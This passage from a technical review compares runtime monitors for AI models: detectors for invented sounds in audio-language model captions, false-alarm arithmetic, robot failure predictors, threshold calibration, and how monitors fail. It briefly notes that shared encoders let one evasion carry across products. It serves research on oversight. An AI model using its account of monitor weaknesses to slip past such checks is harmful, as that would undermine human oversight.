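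The end of prefill is the earliest point where the model has combined the input with the question, and HALP's probes predict wrong answers far better there than at the encoder. A monitor for selective generation can run after the answer is complete. Few studies compare several of these positions on one task with the same labels.

### Checking the sounds named in a caption

*REVE* (Song, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison for audio captions. Audio-language models sometimes mention sounds that are not in the recording, such as thunder in a clip of rain, and the paper aimed to find and delete these mentions.

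Their main target was Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder turns a ten-second clip into 750 vectors h₁ … h₇₅₀. Software searches the finished caption for the names of sounds in AudioSet, a large labelled collection of audio clips. For each kind of sound c, a linear readout scores both the average vector e and every single vector:

g = w·e + b  and  aₜ = w·hₜ + b.

g and the aₜ are computed with the same weights, so g is the average of the aₜ. Suppose a dog barks for one second out of ten, and the vectors score 5 during the bark and −1 otherwise. The average is −0.4, which would indicate no dog, but the maximum is 5. Song and colleagues therefore combine the average with the spread and the maximum. A separate readout uses the average vector of each quarter of the recording, and a final step merges the two scores with a correction for each kind of sound. If the result is below a threshold, the software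 deletes the mention of that sound.

Each method's threshold was the strictest that kept at least 75% of the correct mentions on a set of development clips. The table gives results on 500 other clips. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Method | What it reads | Correct mentions kept | False mentions removed | Remaining mentions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Output probabilities | 81.0% | 33.3% | 82% |
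| Decoder probe | Last decoder layer | 74.7% | 75.5% | 64% |
| Simple encoder readout | Average encoder vector | 77.4% | 87.8% | 46% |
| Full method | All encoder vectors | 75.6% | 92.9% | 34% |
| CED-Tiny | The recording, with a separate model | 78.6% | 92.7% | 33% |
| CED-Base | The recording, with a separate model | 75.8% | 93.8% | 31% |

Even the simple encoder readout removed more false mentions than the decoder probe while keeping more correct ones. The full method reuses vectors that the model has already computed, so it adds 0.57 milliseconds per clip, about an eighteenth of the time CED-Base takes.

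The decoder probe read only the last layer and might have done better at another depth, since the middle or later-middle layers predicted errors better in Whisper and several vision-language models. The AudioSet labels are another weakness because, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, they can omit sounds that are present. By these labels, 84.4% of the mentions in the original captions were false, but some of the deleted mentions were probably right. Song and colleagues also trained their readouts on AudioSet labels, so the readouts may have learned which sounds annotators tend to list.

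To avoid missing labels, they tested their method on mixed recordings of known sounds. It reached an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.901 for CED-Base. They did not report a decoder probe for this test, so the encoder and decoder can be compared only on AudioSet. They also did not report one for the two other audio-language models they tried. The full method removed fewer false mentions on those models (80.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 74.3% for SALMONN).

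The method reads the encoder but acts only after the caption is finished, because the caption determines which sounds it checks. The scores don't depend on the caption, so a system could compute them for all several hundred kinds of sound before the decoder starts, then look up the score for each sound as it appears in the caption.

### Checking the part of the recording behind a claim

The detector in *From Attention to Semantics* (Sun, Lv and colleagues, 2026) also runs after the description is finished, but it uses the decoder's attention to choose which part of the recording to check. For each sound in the description, it finds the audio positions that received the most attention in a group of middle layers, then compares the decoder's states at those positions with stored states from written captions. A position supports the sound if the most similar captions mention that sound or a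 related one. The detector flags any sound with too little support.

This extra step was necessary because Audio Flamingo 3 attended to the audio about as much when it described invented sounds as when it described real ones. When it described a goat that wasn't in the recording, it attended strongly to certain moments, but the captions retrieved for those moments did not fit a goat.

Audio Flamingo 3 invented 38.7% of the sounds it named in AudioSet recordings. The detector found 66% of these invented sounds, and 86% of its flags were right. On a synthetic collection, where the model invented only 2.7% of the sounds it named, the detector found 47% of them, and 75% of its flags were right. The second result is imprecise because the percentages imply only 19 invented sounds among roughly 700. The detector found nine of the 19 and wrongly flagged three real sounds.

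Silencing the moments associated with the goat removed it from a new description, but also removed the real sound of running water. Sun and colleagues then avoided silencing moments that supported other sounds. On the AudioSet recordings, this lowered one measure of invented sounds from 22.7% to 14.9% without reducing the share of real sounds in the descriptions. The repair takes far more computation than deleting a phrase because the model has to process the edited recording and write a second description.

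### Most alarms can be false

Three false flags among about 685 real sounds is a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Monitors need rates that low when abnormal inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are abnormal, and a monitor flags 90% of the abnormal inputs and 5% of the normal ones. It raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% of its alarms are correct.

If π is the share of abnormal inputs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

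πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang et al., 2026) applies this formula to a monitor that predicts when a robot will fail. If calibration guarantees a minimum for d and a maximum for f, the formula then gives a minimum for the share of alarms that are correct. This minimum was between 58% and 71% in the paper, but failures were common in the tasks it tested. In the example with 1% abnormal inputs, f would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct.

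Requiring two monitors to agree can achieve much more than that, provided their errors are independent. Both monitors in the table have the same rates as in the example.

| When the system raises an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags the input | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Both of two independent monitors flag it | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Either of two independent monitors flags it | 99 | 965 | 9% |
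| Both flag it, but they share half of their false alarms | 81 to 90 | 248 | About 25% |

Making a single monitor stricter would work less well than using two. If its scores for normal and abnormal inputs follow bell curves of equal width, cutting its false alarms to 25 would cut its true alarms from 90 to about 55. Using two monitors can also save compute, because the one that takes more compute needs to run only on inputs the other flags. In the example, that is 585 of the 10,000 inputs.

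Monitors that read the same encoder states are not independent. A harmless photograph with odd lighting has an unusual encoder vector, so a distance score and a probe may both flag it. Moving one monitor to the decoder doesn't fully solve this, because the decoder's information about the photograph comes from the same encoder.

Song and colleagues' two readouts had AUROCs of 0.907 and 0.909 separately and 0.931 together. Two independent detectors with those separate AUROCs would reach about 0.97 together if their scores followed bell curves of equal width. The readouts used the same vectors and training labels, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

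A monitor with its own encoder should be more independent of the model it monitors, although an odd photograph may be unusual input for both encoders. A monitor could also combine different kinds of evidence, like the Whisper detector that used both decoder states and features of the text.

### Robots that check themselves while moving

Robotics researchers have compared monitors on inputs, internal states and outputs more directly than most language-model researchers have. Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model usually plans a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part, and the model then plans again from new images. A monitor can therefore act between plans, before the task is over.

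Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested an encoder monitor and an action monitor on five tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair. Their robots ran on smaller models, each trained for one task. The encoder monitor uses two small networks, g and f, which both read the encoder's vector o. The network g has fixed random weights, and the researchers train f to copy its output on successful attempts. The score

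s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

is high for unfamiliar images, where f has not learned to copy g. The action monitor samples many possible plans for the same moment and measures how widely they scatter, in a way that tolerates a choice between a few clear options.

| Alarm | Balanced accuracy | Average time of detection, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder monitor | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Action monitor | 0.74 | 0.25 |
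| Both must agree | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The encoder monitor gave the earliest warnings, but warnings were most accurate when the encoder and decoder monitors agreed. The combined monitor caught 91% of failures but also stopped 35% of the attempts that would have succeeded. With the same type of threshold, stopping whenever either monitor raised an alarm caught every failure but also stopped 95% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The researchers note that the two scores are not independent. They also chose each method's settings using its results on these same tasks, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

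Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, found a similar trade-off in two vision-language-action models. Their internal score is a Mahalanobis distance in the last layer before the actions, and their action score measures how much each new plan contradicts the previous one. The internal score tended to give earlier warnings, while the action score tended to be more accurate. They raised an alarm when either score was high. Running both added only 1% to 2% to the model's planning time.

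### Hidden states or actions

Studies disagree about whether monitoring internal states or actions works better on unseen tasks. In *SAFE* (2025), a small network trained on the model's last-layer states averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on such tasks. The best distance score and the best measure of consistency between plans each averaged 0.74, and the best measure of token uncertainty averaged 0.62. The consistency and uncertainty measures did not apply to every model.

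*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking. Its detector uses only the size of the planned movements and the average squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap. If the old plan put the robot's arm at positions 3 and 4 over the next two moments and the new plan puts it at 5 and 7, the difference is (2² + 3²)/2 = 6.5. Using only the first quarter of each attempt, the detector averaged 0.74 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.65 for one of *SAFE*'s networks. Huang and colleagues argue that internal states mix the robot's behaviour with the look of the scene, so a probe learns the scenes it trained on.

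Podolinsky and colleagues then found that monitoring internal states worked clearly better than monitoring actions. They trained their probe only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure, so that it would learn what leads to a failure instead of what one looks like. They scored detectors by the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. On tasks that required a new skill, their probe scored 39%, *SAFE*'s best network scored 30%, and Huang and colleagues' action detector scored 14%. Random alarms would score at most 20%.

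In all three studies, the researchers' own detector performed best, so some of the disagreement may reflect how carefully each group tuned the detectors it compared against its own. The amount of data may also matter. Huang and colleagues trained on 50 attempts per task and found that their detector improved a great deal with more data, whereas Podolinsky and colleagues' whole dataset averages only about 13 per task.

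Results on real robots are weaker for both approaches. Huang and colleagues moved their detector from simulation to a humanoid robot without retraining it, and it judged 11 of 24 attempts correctly, while *SAFE*'s network judged five. Either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been right at least 12 times. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), monitors that read sparse features had median AUROCs of 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation but only 0.70 and 0.60 on a real robot. On two sets of simulated tasks, only 7% to 38% of alarms, depending on the monitor, came before the failure, so most were too late to prevent it.

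*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to gain time by adding a prediction. One part of the monitor judges the current images, and another predicts how the situation will look after the proposed movement and uses that to estimate the risk of failure.

### Thresholds that stop working

A monitor that runs many times per task needs a stricter threshold than one that runs once. A robot that replans every 0.4 seconds makes 100 checks in 40 seconds. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful attempts would trigger at least one.

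*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) describes a probe that predicted failures well but also gave frequent warnings on clean images. Mahato and Ren covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the success rate of OpenVLA, a robot model, from 57% to 17%. A linear probe in the middle of the language model identified the moments shortly before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972, while a measure of how much the actions varied under slight changes to the image scored 0.496. However, they set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of single moments with clean images, so about one such moment in twenty exceeded it by design. The probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt with clean images.

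The probe had also trained on the same tasks and starting positions it was tested on. When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead of covering it, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.689.

Huang and colleagues use a safer rule. They take the highest score from each successful attempt and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these attempts exceeds it. The rule is guaranteed to limit false alarms to that share only if new attempts resemble those used to set the threshold. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, a threshold of this kind kept false alarms below the target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% of runs on unseen tasks.

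Their own calibration method requires a threshold to meet both a limit on false alarms and a minimum for early detection, with a safety margin. For 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target, it found no threshold that qualified. When it found one, false alarms stayed below the target in every run on familiar tasks and in 40% to 86% of runs on unseen tasks. An operator would still need to keep checking the false-alarm rate after deployment, because a new camera or group of users can change the scores even when the model is working correctly.

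### Shared encoders, updates and closed models

Many products use the same few encoders. OpenVLA combines the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, and Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper. If two products use identical encoder weights, one monitor for blurred images or audio without speech can serve both, though each may need its own threshold. However, an altered image that evades the monitor in one product may also evade it in the other. A monitor that predicts wrong answers is harder to share, because different decoders make different mistakes.

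An update that changes the encoder or decoder can change the meaning of the numbers a probe reads. Refitting the probe usually takes little time or money. Podolinsky and colleagues trained theirs in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card and paid about a cent per failed attempt for automatic labels. Running the updated robot often enough to collect failures takes much longer. Seligmann and colleagues' distance score needs no failures, but it requires another pass through the model's fine-tuning data, which took about an hour for one task.

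Customers usually can't read a closed model's internal states. Huang and colleagues' detector still works because it needs only the planned movements. It also transfers to some extent between robot models. After training on one, it scored between 0.58 and 0.70 on another.

A customer of a closed audio or image model can run a separate open model on the same input. In Song and colleagues' test, a separate model, CED-Base, removed slightly more false mentions than the method that used Qwen2-Audio's own encoder. Access to internal states made the check faster in that test, but no more accurate. But a separate model cannot show what the closed model's encoder failed to pass on.

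### Failures on ordinary input

No input monitor can be expected to catch bad behaviour on ordinary input. OpenVLA failed 43 of Mahato and Ren's 100 attempts with clean images, and a perfect detector of covered or shifted images would have flagged none of them. A robot can choose the wrong target even when the camera image is normal. *Body and Soul* (2026) reports that robots chose the wrong target in 24% of failures and lost track of the order of steps or their progress in another 19%.

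Internal and action monitors can miss such failures too. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their monitors may miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its internal states look familiar and its plans stay consistent. They suggest adding a vision-language model to check whether the robot is following its instruction.

Timing faults are also hard to catch from single observations. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several detectors recognised altered observations with high accuracy, but delayed observations and changes in how the craft responded to its controls remained hard to detect. A delayed observation can look normal because it was correct a moment earlier.

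The opposite mistake is to stop a model that can cope with an unusual input. *SAFE* argues against treating every unseen situation as a failure, because general-purpose robots constantly meet new tasks and complete many of them. Mahato and Ren's test of changed colours may not be a reliable example of this. The model had no failures in 100 attempts with changed colours, but it failed 43 times with unchanged colours. An error in the test or its records seems more likely than a benefit from the new colours.
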